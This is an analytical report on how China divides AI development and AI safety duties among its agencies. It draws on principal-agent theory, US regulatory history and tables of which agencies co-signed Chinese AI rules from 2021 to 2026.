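# How China divides AI development and AI safety among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministries and the China AI Safety and Development Association

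## China's AI agencies and the meaning of "safety and development"

China divides responsibility for artificial intelligence among several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) lead most of the work to develop the industry. Other ministries contribute to regulation or development. Since February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight institutions, has represented China in dealings with AI safety institutes, which are backed by Britain and other governments to study and test advanced models.

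Chinese leaders often pair safety and development, the two aims in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that when Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first point was innovation-driven development and his second was that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control. Such speeches don't establish whether the same officials handle both promotion (plans, funding, computing power, subsidies and other ways to make AI grow or spread) and control (binding rules, filings, tests, penalties and other work to limit harm). Finding out requires knowing who the officials are and whom they answer to.

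### The map of agencies

Communist Party commissions set political direction. Below them, the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large national plans, such as the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of 2025, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. The ministries, the CAC and the NDRC write nearly all of the regulations. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, warns against taking the distinction between Party and state too seriously. Real power lies with the Party, which exercises it over some bodies through direct reporting lines and over others through Party committees inside them.

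Xi has played a smaller part in AI rules than outsiders tend to suppose. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found no sign that Xi had dictated the rules as he dictated COVID policy or the cancellation of the Ant Group share sale. State media did not credit him with directing them, and many provisions trace back to think tanks and academics. As of 2023, Xi set a direction that nobody would contradict, and the agencies competed over the rest. He has since spoken to the Politburo about AI's unprecedented risks, so he may now take a closer interest.

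NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) shows each body's formal place as of December 2023, and Sheehan's guide is the source for most of the information on their tasks and leaders.

| Body | Main task in AI | Formal place | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Binding rules; registration and testing of algorithms and models | Party office with a second, State Council nameplate | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (chair: Cai Qi) |
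| NDRC | Economic planning, computing infrastructure, AI+ | Constituent department of the State Council | Premier Li Qiang; Vice Premiers Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |
| MIIT | Industrial uses of AI and the standards for them | Constituent department | State Council (Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing) |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy and funding | Constituent department; also the office of a Party commission | Central Science and Technology Commission (chair: Ding Xuexiang) |
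| Ministry of Public Security | Law enforcement side of regulation | Constituent department | State Council |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Constituent department | State Council |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy | Constituent department | State Council; Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Market rules; national standards administration | Organisation directly under the State Council | State Council |

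Unlike the other agencies, the CAC is both a regulator that fines companies and the office of a Party commission. It began in May 2011 as a sub-office of the State Council Information Office, with orders to clean up the internet, and its first director was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. In 2014 it merged with the office of a new Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi, and in 2018 the Party raised that group to a full commission. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) cites a 2018 State Council notice that describes the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and lists it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. Xi later handed the commission to Cai Qi, his chief of staff, according to three official sources cited in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar,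 sources say*.

As of 2022, the CAC published neither its internal structure nor its annual budget, although MIIT and many Party organisations publish theirs. This makes it harder to tell how separate the CAC is from the promoters of AI, because staff and money are two of the first things to compare.

The NDRC, by contrast, is a "super ministry" with broad powers over funding. Its early AI work was building computing infrastructure, and after ChatGPT appeared the leadership reportedly asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries as well. It also oversees the National Data Administration, whose origin is a small example of leaders separating promotion from control. The CAC used to lead on data and focused on regulating it. When the leadership decided in 2023 that data should do more for the economy, it set up the new administration under the NDRC and moved some of the CAC's power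 there, rather than giving the CAC a second mission. The administration's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

MIIT both promotes and controls AI. It leads on industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's AI regulations. Much of the technical work behind those regulations comes from institutes under MIIT, above all the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests and certifies AI systems. In August 2026 a vice minister, Xin Guobin, announced that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Most of those standards could be the kind that help factories buy machines that work together, rather than the kind that set tests models have to pass.

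MOST has moved from running AI policy to advising on it. A March 2023 reform plan (Xinhua, 2023) established a Central Science and Technology Commission and reorganised the ministry, which then became the commission's office. People in China now compare MOST, loosely, to the White House's science office, though it still hands out research money. MOST had also pushed for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive research fields, including AI, but MIIT had the lead on the final regulation in 2025.

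The remaining four bodies matter less from day to day. The Ministry of State Security is worth watching because its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In the foreign ministry, the arms control department coordinates AI affairs.

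### Who led when

In 2016 the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC jointly issued an AI plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five Chinese AI documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that this plan and the State Council's 2017 plan set large goals but were vague about who should meet them. In practice, MOST took charge from 2017. It set up the advisory committees and directed money to research, while the CAC had only a marginal role.

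The Carnegie Endowment dates the CAC's rise from 2020, when the Party began cracking down on big technology companies. The CAC issued its first binding regulation on algorithms at the end of 2021. In January 2022, Sheehan's *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* described three approaches that were still competing: the CAC wrote rules, CAICT built tests and certificates, and MOST issued ethical principles and relied on companies to police themselves. Sheehan judged the CAC clearly the strongest of the three, partly because it had the most bureaucratic weight.

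The NDRC moved up in rank after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which came during China's worst economic patch in decades. It was the second body to sign the generative AI regulation of July 2023, after the CAC and ahead of five others. The order of signatures is one of the few outward signs of rank in this system, and the Carnegie Endowment ties such rankings to budgets and careers. For the period after early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, the Carnegie Endowment listed the lead agency only as "TBD". Sheehan's 2026 guide shows two lead agencies, the CAC for regulation and testing and the NDRC for coordination and AI+.

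The Carnegie Endowment's explanation for these shifts is that leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when China seems to be falling behind. This fits the record up to 2025, but that record covers only three periods, and technological confidence and economic growth moved together in all of them, so nobody can tell from it which one caused the shifts. Whatever the cause, the balance between agencies changed too. The CAC became more prominent when the leadership emphasized control, and the NDRC when it emphasized growth. That is roughly what one would expect if different agencies handled promotion and control. But the CAC also softened its own generative AI rules in 2023, which an agency with no concern for growth would have had little reason to do.

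### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security." In English discussions of AI, "safety" usually means that a system does no harm by accident and stays under its operators' control. "Security" means protection against attackers or, when a state uses the word, against threats to its territory and its rule. A Chinese official who says *anquan* can mean either or both, so translators have to choose which English word to use.

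Translators choose differently even for the same text. China has a technical standard for generative AI services that the Carnegie Endowment calls "Basic Security Requirements", while the translators at CSET wrote "safety". Neither is wrong. The standard covers more than 30 risks. Algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement are on the list, and the same document has guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. In the official English of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, both renderings turn up in a single sentence, which promises to ensure "AI safety" and to act on risks to "national security". (TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee, and it works under the CAC's guidance.)

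In December 2024 China's main AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw as strongly similar to international thinking about catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading. Its main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025, also in the name of AI *anquan*. The standards require developers to guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update monthly. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity". Ten of the companies behind the pledge contributed to the standards, so they almost certainly knew how the state uses the word.

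This argument is a convincing warning against counting mentions of "AI safety" in Chinese documents, but its account of what *anquan* means is too narrow and now dated. The word can cover both censorship and loss of control over AI, and the CAC's work has come to cover more of that range. For years the CAC was mainly concerned with what it calls content security, which means keeping AI output within China's political and legal limits on speech. Sheehan describes how, over roughly the two years to 2026, the CAC and the bodies under it took up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents and loss of human control. Xi's Shanghai speech was similarly broad. Xinhua reports that, under the single heading of risk, he asked that humans keep control of AI and objected to countries that overstretch "national security" in dealing with it. Whether a Chinese text on AI *anquan*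 is about extreme risks, political speech or both can be judged from the risks it lists, but not reliably from its title.

### Where the pairing comes from

For most of the reform era, development was the Party's top aim. Deng Xiaoping called it "the fixed principle" in 1992, and Jiang Zemin made the phrase official doctrine. Xi Jinping began to change this ranking in an April 2014 speech to the first meeting of the National Security Commission. In the English text, *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he calls development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. He named eleven kinds of security in the speech, from military to ecological, so *anquan* ("security" or "safety") already had a very broad meaning before anyone applied it to AI. The slogan officials now repeat, "integrate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), also dates from 2014.

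The slogan caught on slowly. For several years it appeared only in security documents or in the security sections of broader ones, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*. The five-year plan of 2016 kept the old language, which made development the "first priority". The same paper suggests that the delay may be a sign of the limits on Xi's power in his first term. In October 2020 the Central Committee put the slogan into its guidance for the next five-year plan, and the plan itself gave it a separate section in 2021. The Party Congress of 2022 then made it a general principle of government, no longer just part of security theory, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *What is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase*. It is again a principle that economic policy must follow in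 the plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Li and Wu's *Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security*.

The slogan "safety and development" grew out of arguments about growth and the safety of the regime. AI played little part in its history, and it applies to food and energy as much as to algorithms. A Chinese institution that puts the two words together in its name is using standard Party vocabulary, and its founders did not necessarily have a theory of AI governance in mind.

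Xi gives development "equal weight" with security in general but ranks it below political security. In December 2020 he told the Politburo that development and security were "of equal importance" and that each should strengthen the other. His next point was that political security, the security of state power and the political system, must have the highest priority. Both statements appear in the English text of his *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023). For AI, this suggests that rules on political speech should be the last to be relaxed when growth is at stake, and that rules against other harms lack this protection.

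Official writers rank both development and security first. A Chinese text in Sinocism's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* calls development the "first priority" (第一要务) and national security the "top matter" (头等大事), and gives them equal weight. In 2020 Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, addressed the contradiction by comparing them to the two wheels of a cart or the two wings of a bird. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors point out that he had a stake in this answer, since it gave security officials a place in economic planning. Outside observers are blunter in the seminar summary in RSIS's *Beijing's National Security Strategy After the 20th Communist Party Congress*, which says that development remains a priority but security can now override it.

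In AI policy, the same doctrine has also supported arguments for development. When regulators eased the generative AI rules in 2023, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the period "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." By this reasoning, lighter rules for AI companies are a security policy because weakness endangers the state. Chen, by contrast, had used the link between the two aims to argue for more security in economic planning. Because the doctrine can support both positions, officials cannot use it to decide which aim should yield in a given case.

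The phrase "safety and development" also doesn't specify which agency should do the work. The Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* describes the Chinese approach as "two hands, both strong", one advancing development and the other safeguarding security. A single agency could do both, with the same superiors, staff and budget, which would fuse the two functions. Or agencies with different superiors could each take one, and the functions would be separate even if every agency repeated the slogan. A transport ministry, for example, may tell all its staff to care about both speed and accidents but leave accident investigations to another body.

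Agencies that share the slogan "safety and development" do not necessarily share functions. The CAC and the NDRC appear separate because the CAC answers to Cai Qi's commission and the NDRC to the premier and two vice premiers. MIIT is harder to place because it works on both safety and development. All the reporting lines eventually meet at the top of the Party, as they do in almost any government, so the degree of separation depends largely on how far up the hierarchy one has to go to find a single person responsible for both.

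## What theory says about putting promotion and safety in one body

The level of the hierarchy at which one person becomes responsible for both growth and safety matters only if combining the two jobs lower down does some damage. The best-known argument that it does comes from economics and began with a debate over teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they will drill the basic skills on the test at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. Opponents of such schemes said a flat salary would work better. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out the conditions under which it does.

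### The multitask model

In the model a boss (the "principal") relies on someone else (the "agent") to do more than one task. Take an AI ministry as the agent, growth and safety as its tasks, and the country's leaders as the boss. The leaders can count growth in revenue, users and data centres. They can't observe safety, since a year without a disaster may mean careful work or just luck. What they can do is offer the ministry a reward, *a*, for each unit of growth. If they measure growth without error, the best reward is

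*a* = *G* − *s* × *V*

where *G* is the value of one more unit of effort on growth, *V* is the value of one more unit of effort on safety, and *s* is the amount of safety effort the ministry drops for each extra unit it puts into growth. So the leaders should pay less for growth than growth is worth, and the discount is the value of the safety it pushes out.

Suppose that without any reward the ministry's staff put 4 units of effort into growth and 4 into safety. (The model assumes that people do some work unprompted.) Each point of reward adds 4/3 of a unit to growth and takes 2/3 of a unit from safety, so *s* is ½. A unit of growth is worth 3 and a unit of safety is worth 6. Leaders who ignored safety would set the reward at 3, the full value of growth. Effort on growth would then rise from 4 to 8, a gain of 12, and effort on safety would fall from 4 to 2, a loss of 12, so the staff would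 work harder with no net gain. The formula gives a best reward of 3 − ½ × 6 = 0, which means a flat salary. If safety were worth only 3 a unit, the best reward would be 1.5. If it were worth 8, the best reward would be −1, meaning that leaders should penalise growth even though it is valuable.

Errors in the growth figures further weaken the case for rewards. The leaders then divide the result by 1 + *r* × *σ*² × *k*, where *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance of the error and *k* measures how quickly extra growth work becomes a burden.

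In the extreme case, both tasks draw on the same pool of attention and an hour on either is equally tiring. Even the smallest reward for growth then pulls all the attention away from safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't put courtesy or attention to detail into a contract. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time.

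Flat pay protects safety but gives up some growth. Separating the two tasks can recover some of that growth. Suppose two offices will each work 40 hours a week on flat pay and 50 with a bonus. If both offices do both tasks, the leaders can't risk a bonus, and they get perhaps 40 hours of growth work and 40 of safety work in total. If one office does only growth and the other only safety, the leaders can pay the growth office a bonus and get 50 hours of growth work and still 40 of safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that, with two workers who put in different amounts of effort, the boss should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one and the easiest to the other, even if the two have identical abilities.

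In this example, the gain from separating promotion and safety is entirely in growth. A government that wants to promote AI as hard as possible therefore has a reason to give responsibility for safety to a separate body, regardless of how much it cares about safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that two agents should never share responsibility for the same task, because both then carry the risk of a bad result. Seven agencies signed China's 2023 generative AI regulation, but the model is about whose career suffers if a rule fails, and signing a rule doesn't by itself make an agency answerable for its results.

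Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the model to American federal agencies. Their political masters reward and punish them through budgets, changes to their powers, unpleasant hearings and the removal of political appointees, which are blunter tools than wages or commission. Still, Biber expects agencies to neglect any goal that is hard to measure and interferes with a measurable one. This can happen even when officials are honest, independent of industry and sincerely committed to all of their masters' goals. Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which concentrated on timber and was slow to collect information on wildlife even after Congress had added wildlife to its duties. Parts of Congress also kept asking for more timber. Sometimes an agency's masters are content with the neglect, in which case it isn't an organisational failure.

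For AI, the effect of combining promotion and safety depends heavily on which kind of *anquan* the leaders want. They can roughly measure content security by asking a model a list of forbidden questions and counting the bad answers, but they have no comparable measure of the chance that a very capable model escapes its operators' control. The theory therefore suggests that censorship would survive fairly well inside a body that promotes AI, while work on loss of control would suffer. It suggests the same problem would arise even in a separate safety agency that handles both kinds of risk, as the CAC now does, because its staff could score well on content security while neglecting loss of control.

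### The case for combining them

Under the same formula, combining the jobs is better when *s* is negative, that is, when work on growth makes safety work easier. With *s* at −½ and the other numbers as in the first example, the best reward is 3 + 3 = 6, twice what growth alone is worth, because every unit of growth also brings some safety.

A dispute over the US Federal Reserve shows how this can happen. *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan's 2017 book on regulators that also have other jobs, describes a March 2010 congressional hearing on whether the Fed should keep supervising banks while setting monetary policy. Ben Bernanke, then its chair, and Paul Volcker, a former chair, said the Fed's expertise made it uniquely fit to supervise. Supporters added that contact with banks gave it data for setting policy. Critics replied that it might be tempted to set policy to protect the struggling banks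 it supervised. Congress let the Fed keep its supervisory role.

Carrigan argues that both sides can have a point because two goals can conflict even when the daily tasks behind them overlap. This seems likely in AI. An engineer who can find out what a model can do is useful both to officials who want factories to adopt it and to officials who want to stop it from helping hackers, and China has a limited supply of such engineers.

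Combining the jobs also forces somebody to weigh benefits against harms. The US Food and Drug Administration has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and get good ones to patients promptly, so it can't achieve its purpose by refusing everything. Suppose an AI service would add 10 to the economy and cause 4 in expected harm. Officials who answer only for harm do best by blocking it. Officials who answer only for growth would approve it, but they would also approve it if the expected harm were 40. A body that answers for both should approve the service when the expected harm is 4 and block it when the harm is 40, but only if it can see the harm, and the multitask problem arises precisely when the harm is hard to see.

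If separate agencies handle promotion and safety, someone above them has to weigh one goal against the other. For this reason, Biber doubts that splitting agencies is often practical. It would be silly to have different agencies manage logging, mining and grazing on the same land, because they would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would face the original problem of balancing several goals. In China the coordinator is reportedly the NDRC, which itself promotes AI, so separate agencies might not produce an even-handed decision.

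### How combined agencies perform

The broadest evidence comes from the United States. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), the dissertation that became the book, compared 144 federal agencies using the scores the White House budget office gave their programmes under George W. Bush. The scores measured how far each programme met its goals and averaged about 55. Agencies that combined regulation with other functions scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, after adjustment for funding and parent department.

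That supports separation, though it doesn't fit the multitask model very well. The combined agencies did about equally poorly on their promotional and regulatory programmes, with average scores of 49.00 and 48.23. If officials had been sacrificing safety to promotion, the promotional programmes should have done well and the regulatory ones badly. Carrigan traces part of the trouble to staff who weren't sure how their work related to the agency's goals. Clearer priorities might reduce that confusion.

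The scores have weaknesses as evidence about safety. Many of the other functions in the data have nothing to do with promoting an industry. The Bush administration also gave higher marks to agencies with more conservative leanings. Moving from the Labor Department's politics to the Interior Department's raised a score by about 11 points, more than the effect of combining functions. Carrigan also adjusted for politics in a separate test, and the effect of combining functions remained. If safety is as hard to measure as the theory assumes, a budget office could easily have missed that an agency was neglecting it.

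Nobody has run a controlled experiment on this question. Carrigan could only compare agencies that politicians had designed, and politicians may combine functions in fields that would be hard to manage under any arrangement. Comparing an agency before and after a split is not much better, because splits tend to follow disasters. Disasters are rare, so a few years without one would probably have followed anyway, and the reforms usually bring money and attention as well as a new structure.

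Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse largely because they were more likely to be both helping and restraining the same people. By that standard, an agency that subsidises an AI developer and also inspects its models has a worse conflict than one that helps factories buy AI and inspects the developers. Carrigan also warns that separating the functions can lead to poor coordination.

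Both kinds of trouble occurred at the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from American offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of Carrigan's book, the agency deliberately kept its royalty and safety staff apart, and it collected royalties badly mainly because the two groups couldn't coordinate. This differs from a popular theory after the spill, that the royalties had made the agency lax. The leasing and safety staff worked closely together, which made it easier for leasing to take priority over safety. To the extent that it did, Carrigan blames political and public pressure for more drilling.

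That kind of political pressure can also reach a separate regulator. Carrigan describes a costly cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them to protect a neglected goal and may later merge them again. A formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) implies that coordination matters most when having several goals causes the most confusion. The agencies that seem most in need of splitting may therefore lose the most if they are split.

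### Three reorganisations

Under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote aviation and to keep it safe. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, and critics said the agency had let cost-cutting affect safety. The transportation secretary then asked Congress to reconsider the mandate, according to Lunken in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* A Senate bill that year had a section called "Elimination of dual mandate", and in October Congress removed language about promoting aviation from the Act.

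The change was smaller than that title suggests. Biber quotes the US Code of 2000, which still directed the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The agency was also not split up, and it stayed inside the Department of Transportation. Even a Senate proposal to give it much more autonomy, summarised in a congressional conference report, would have left it there.

Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law required the commission to encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety, which it tried to do without requirements that would hold back the industry's growth, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *History*. The commission put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved it to another site in 1963, but remained responsible for both jobs. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed a law that broke up the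 commission, leaving nobody below the president responsible for both promotion and safety. The NRC, which took over safety regulation, and a separate agency for energy research and development opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

China's example is the Ministry of Railways, which built the lines, ran the trains and regulated their safety. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. In March 2013 the government abolished the ministry. A new state company took over the trains, and a new State Railway Administration took over safety regulation. The ministry's enormous debts and a corruption case that brought down its minister were also reasons for the change. The reform separated safety regulation from the operator but not from the planners, because the new regulator came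 under the Ministry of Transport, which also took over planning for the railways' development.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

The multitask model has one boss with clear goals, but many specialists doubt that Chinese ministries work under such simple conditions. According to "fragmented authoritarianism", a theory that goes back to work by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg in the 1980s, policy in China emerges from bargaining among agencies and levels of government. The leaders set a direction, but the bodies below them fight over what it means and who gets the money.

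Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, applies this view to AI. Zeng argues that the leadership relies on vague slogans because they leave room for many interests, and that lower officials then reinterpret or sometimes ignore them. Many provinces, for instance, already had AI plans before the 2017 national plan and later relabelled them as a response to it. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, cite a 2023 study by Roberts and colleagues that describes China's AI governance as fragmented authoritarianism. Chen and Xu think this literature pays too little attention to companies and social values, which they say helped shape the rules on children's internet use and online content.

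If the theory is right, major AI rules should be signed by several agencies and contain visible compromises. Agencies should quote the development-and-security doctrine to defend whatever they already do. Disputes between bodies of equal rank, which can't give each other orders, should end in a deal, drag on or go to a shared superior. Agencies should also try to take over some of each other's work, because an agency that promotes AI gets a say in others' safety rules if it has its own safety institute. Fragmentation therefore wouldn't prove that promotion and control are separate, since a government can have a dozen rival agencies that each do some of both.

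The theory's weakness is that almost any outcome looks like a bargain in hindsight. Drafts are better evidence than final texts alone because they sometimes show who gave way. A detailed AI decision from the top leaders that every agency carried out unchanged would count against the theory.

### Five tests

The models and cases suggest five things to check in China.

| Test | Sign that the functions are fused | Sign that they are separated |
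|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | One body has orders both to promote AI and to limit its harms | Different bodies have the two duties |
| Superior | One minister or agency head answers for both | Only the top leadership answers for both |
| Staff and money | The same people do both jobs on one budget | Each side has its own staff and budget |
| Power to block | Safety officials can only advise the promoters | Safety officials can stop a product or programme that the promoters want |
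| Safety information | Test results and incident reports go only to the promoters | They go directly to a body that doesn't answer for growth |

Legal duty is the easiest test to apply and probably the least informative. Congress changed the FAA's legal duty in 1996 without moving the agency within the government. A Chinese document that only repeats the Party's slogan is not evidence either way on this test.

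Whom a safety regulator answers to matters more than whether it is a separate agency. When the Fukushima nuclear disaster began in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator had its own name but belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. To remedy this, the government moved nuclear safety to the environment ministry, according to Carrigan's book. A minister whose reputation depends on an industry's growth is a worse judge of its safety than a head of government who will also be blamed for an accident.

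Two bodies can share a building or a parent organisation and still have separate staff and money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, but the president appoints its director and the Federal Reserve's board can't review its budget. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff had their own director and offices, but they still worked for the body that promoted nuclear power. The test of staff and money can therefore give a different answer from the test of superiors.

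The test of blocking power comes from Biber, who distinguishes agencies that act as "lobbyists" inside government, commenting on other agencies' decisions, from "regulators" that can stop those decisions. The US Fish and Wildlife Service acts as a regulator when another agency's project threatens an endangered species. Blocking power protects a neglected goal better than comments do, but it causes more delay and litigation. When the tests give different answers, the tests of blocking power and of superiors should count most, because they bear directly on what happens when growth and safety conflict.

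The safety information test is the closest to the multitask model, in which problems arise because the boss can't see how well the agent is doing on safety. If bad test results go only to people whose careers depend on growth, the leaders may never learn of them. But shared information is also one of the main benefits of combining the functions, as the Federal Reserve's defenders argued. So promoters' access to safety data doesn't count as fusion, as long as someone else gets the same data without having to ask the promoters for it.

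## What the legal texts assign to each agency

Legal duty is the only test that outsiders can apply using published documents alone, as long as they account for the documents' different ranks. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws, which rank highest. State Council regulations come next, followed by rules that the CAC and the ministries write. These agencies also issue guidelines and notices, which are looser instructions. Almost all of China's AI-specific documents are at the level of the CAC and the ministries.

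That low rank limits what the rules can do. A ministry can't create a new kind of licence on its own. Where no higher law sets a penalty, State Council guidance from 2021 caps a ministry's fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 if the offence harmed life, health or financial security. When a subject falls within the powers of several departments, the Legislation Law requires them to write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. So when several departments sign an AI rule, they may only be following this procedure.

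### Who signs the rules

The table covers the main national AI rules from 2021 to 2026. The guidelines in the last row, on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user), don't bind companies as the other rules do.

| Subject | Issued | In force | Lead agency | Co-signing agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online | 31 December 2021 | March 2022 | CAC | MIIT, Public Security, Market Regulation |
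| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other generated media) | 25 November 2022 | January 2023 | CAC | MIIT, Public Security |
| Generative AI services for the public | July 2023 | August 2023 | CAC | NDRC, Education, MOST, MIIT, Public Security, Radio and Television |
| Labels on AI-generated content | March 2025 | September 2025 | CAC | MIIT, Public Security, Radio and Television |
| Ethics review of AI research and development | March 2026 | March 2026 | MIIT | Nine other departments |
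| Human-like interactive services, such as AI companions | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | CAC | NDRC, MIIT, Public Security, Market Regulation |
| AI agents (guidelines) | 8 May 2026 | – | CAC | NDRC, MIIT |

MIIT, whose main AI job is industrial development, has signed all seven of these controls. The CAC led six of them, and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed five of those six. The seventh is the 2025 draft on ethics review in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which lists the CAC second, after MIIT. The NDRC signed three of the documents, the market and broadcasting regulators two each, and MOST and the education ministry one each.

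The NDRC did not sign any of these texts until the generative AI rules of July 2023. According to Sheehan's list of documents, it was not among the nine bodies, including the Party's Publicity Department, MOST and the education ministry, that signed guidance in September 2021 on governing online algorithms through 2024. Nor did it sign the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. After 2023, it did not sign the labelling rules but did sign the 2026 documents on AI companions and agents.

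One possible reason is that the NDRC takes an interest when a rule decides whether companies can sell a whole new kind of product, whereas labelling is narrower and more technical. Another is that the NDRC became the coordinator of AI policy around 2023 and now signs most major documents. Three signatures are too few to show which explanation is right, but under either one the economic planner would take part when the CAC finishes a major rule.

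In April 2023 the CAC published its generative AI draft alone, and six other agencies joined it on the final text, as PwC China's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes. The CAC also acted alone in issuing the draft on AI companions of 27 December 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) asked the public to write to one of its own bureaus. By April 2026 the NDRC, MIIT, the police and the market regulator had signed as well.

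The statement of principles in Article 3 changed between the draft and the final version. The draft combined "healthy development" with governance by law and ended with a call to prevent misuse and loss of control. The final version begins with the development-and-security doctrine, adds the promotion of innovation, and replaces the call to prevent misuse and loss of control with a hope that these services will improve and do good.

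The NDRC and MIIT may have brought about that change, since they joined when the new wording appeared, but the CAC may also have changed its own mind after a month of public comments. Legal texts show what the agencies agreed on, and sometimes what the CAC wanted at the start, but not what each of the others demanded or which agency gave way. They also don't show whether a ministry that signed a rule ever carries out inspections under it.

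The signatures are more useful for checking forecasts of which agency would lead. In 2023 Sheehan thought the CAC's lead might become less secure as regulation moved beyond online content, and that MOST might gain from new interest in regulating AI research. The CAC has kept its lead even on AI companions and agents, where censorship is only part of the problem. MOST hasn't gained in the same way, and MIIT now leads the AI rules even in research ethics, where MOST drafted the earlier national policy.

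### What "respective duties" leaves open

The 2023 generative AI rules divide the work in Article 16, which lists eight kinds of department, from cyberspace and economic planning to the police and press regulators, and requires them to manage generative AI "in accordance with their respective duties" (依据各自职责). The article contains little else on the subject. It doesn't specify whether the NDRC may inspect a company's models or which agency takes precedence when two disagree.

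The clause refers to each agency's existing powers, so its meaning depends on documents outside the AI rules. Some of the documents that define the CAC's powers are public. The State Council authorised it in 2014 to manage online content, and the Cybersecurity Law makes it the coordinator of cybersecurity work. Neither gives it general power over AI. A model that controls factory machinery and has no contact with the public would be hard to regulate as online content, and MIIT would have a good claim to jurisdiction over it.

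The rules on AI companions are more precise. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, sets out each power. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants.

| Power over AI companion services | CAC | NDRC | MIIT | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
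| Coordinate supervision across the country | Yes | No | No | No |
| Receive companies' safety assessments | Yes | If the CAC shares them | If the CAC shares them | If the CAC shares them |
| Summon a company's head after a serious risk or an incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Punish violations under existing laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Punish violations that no existing law covers | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

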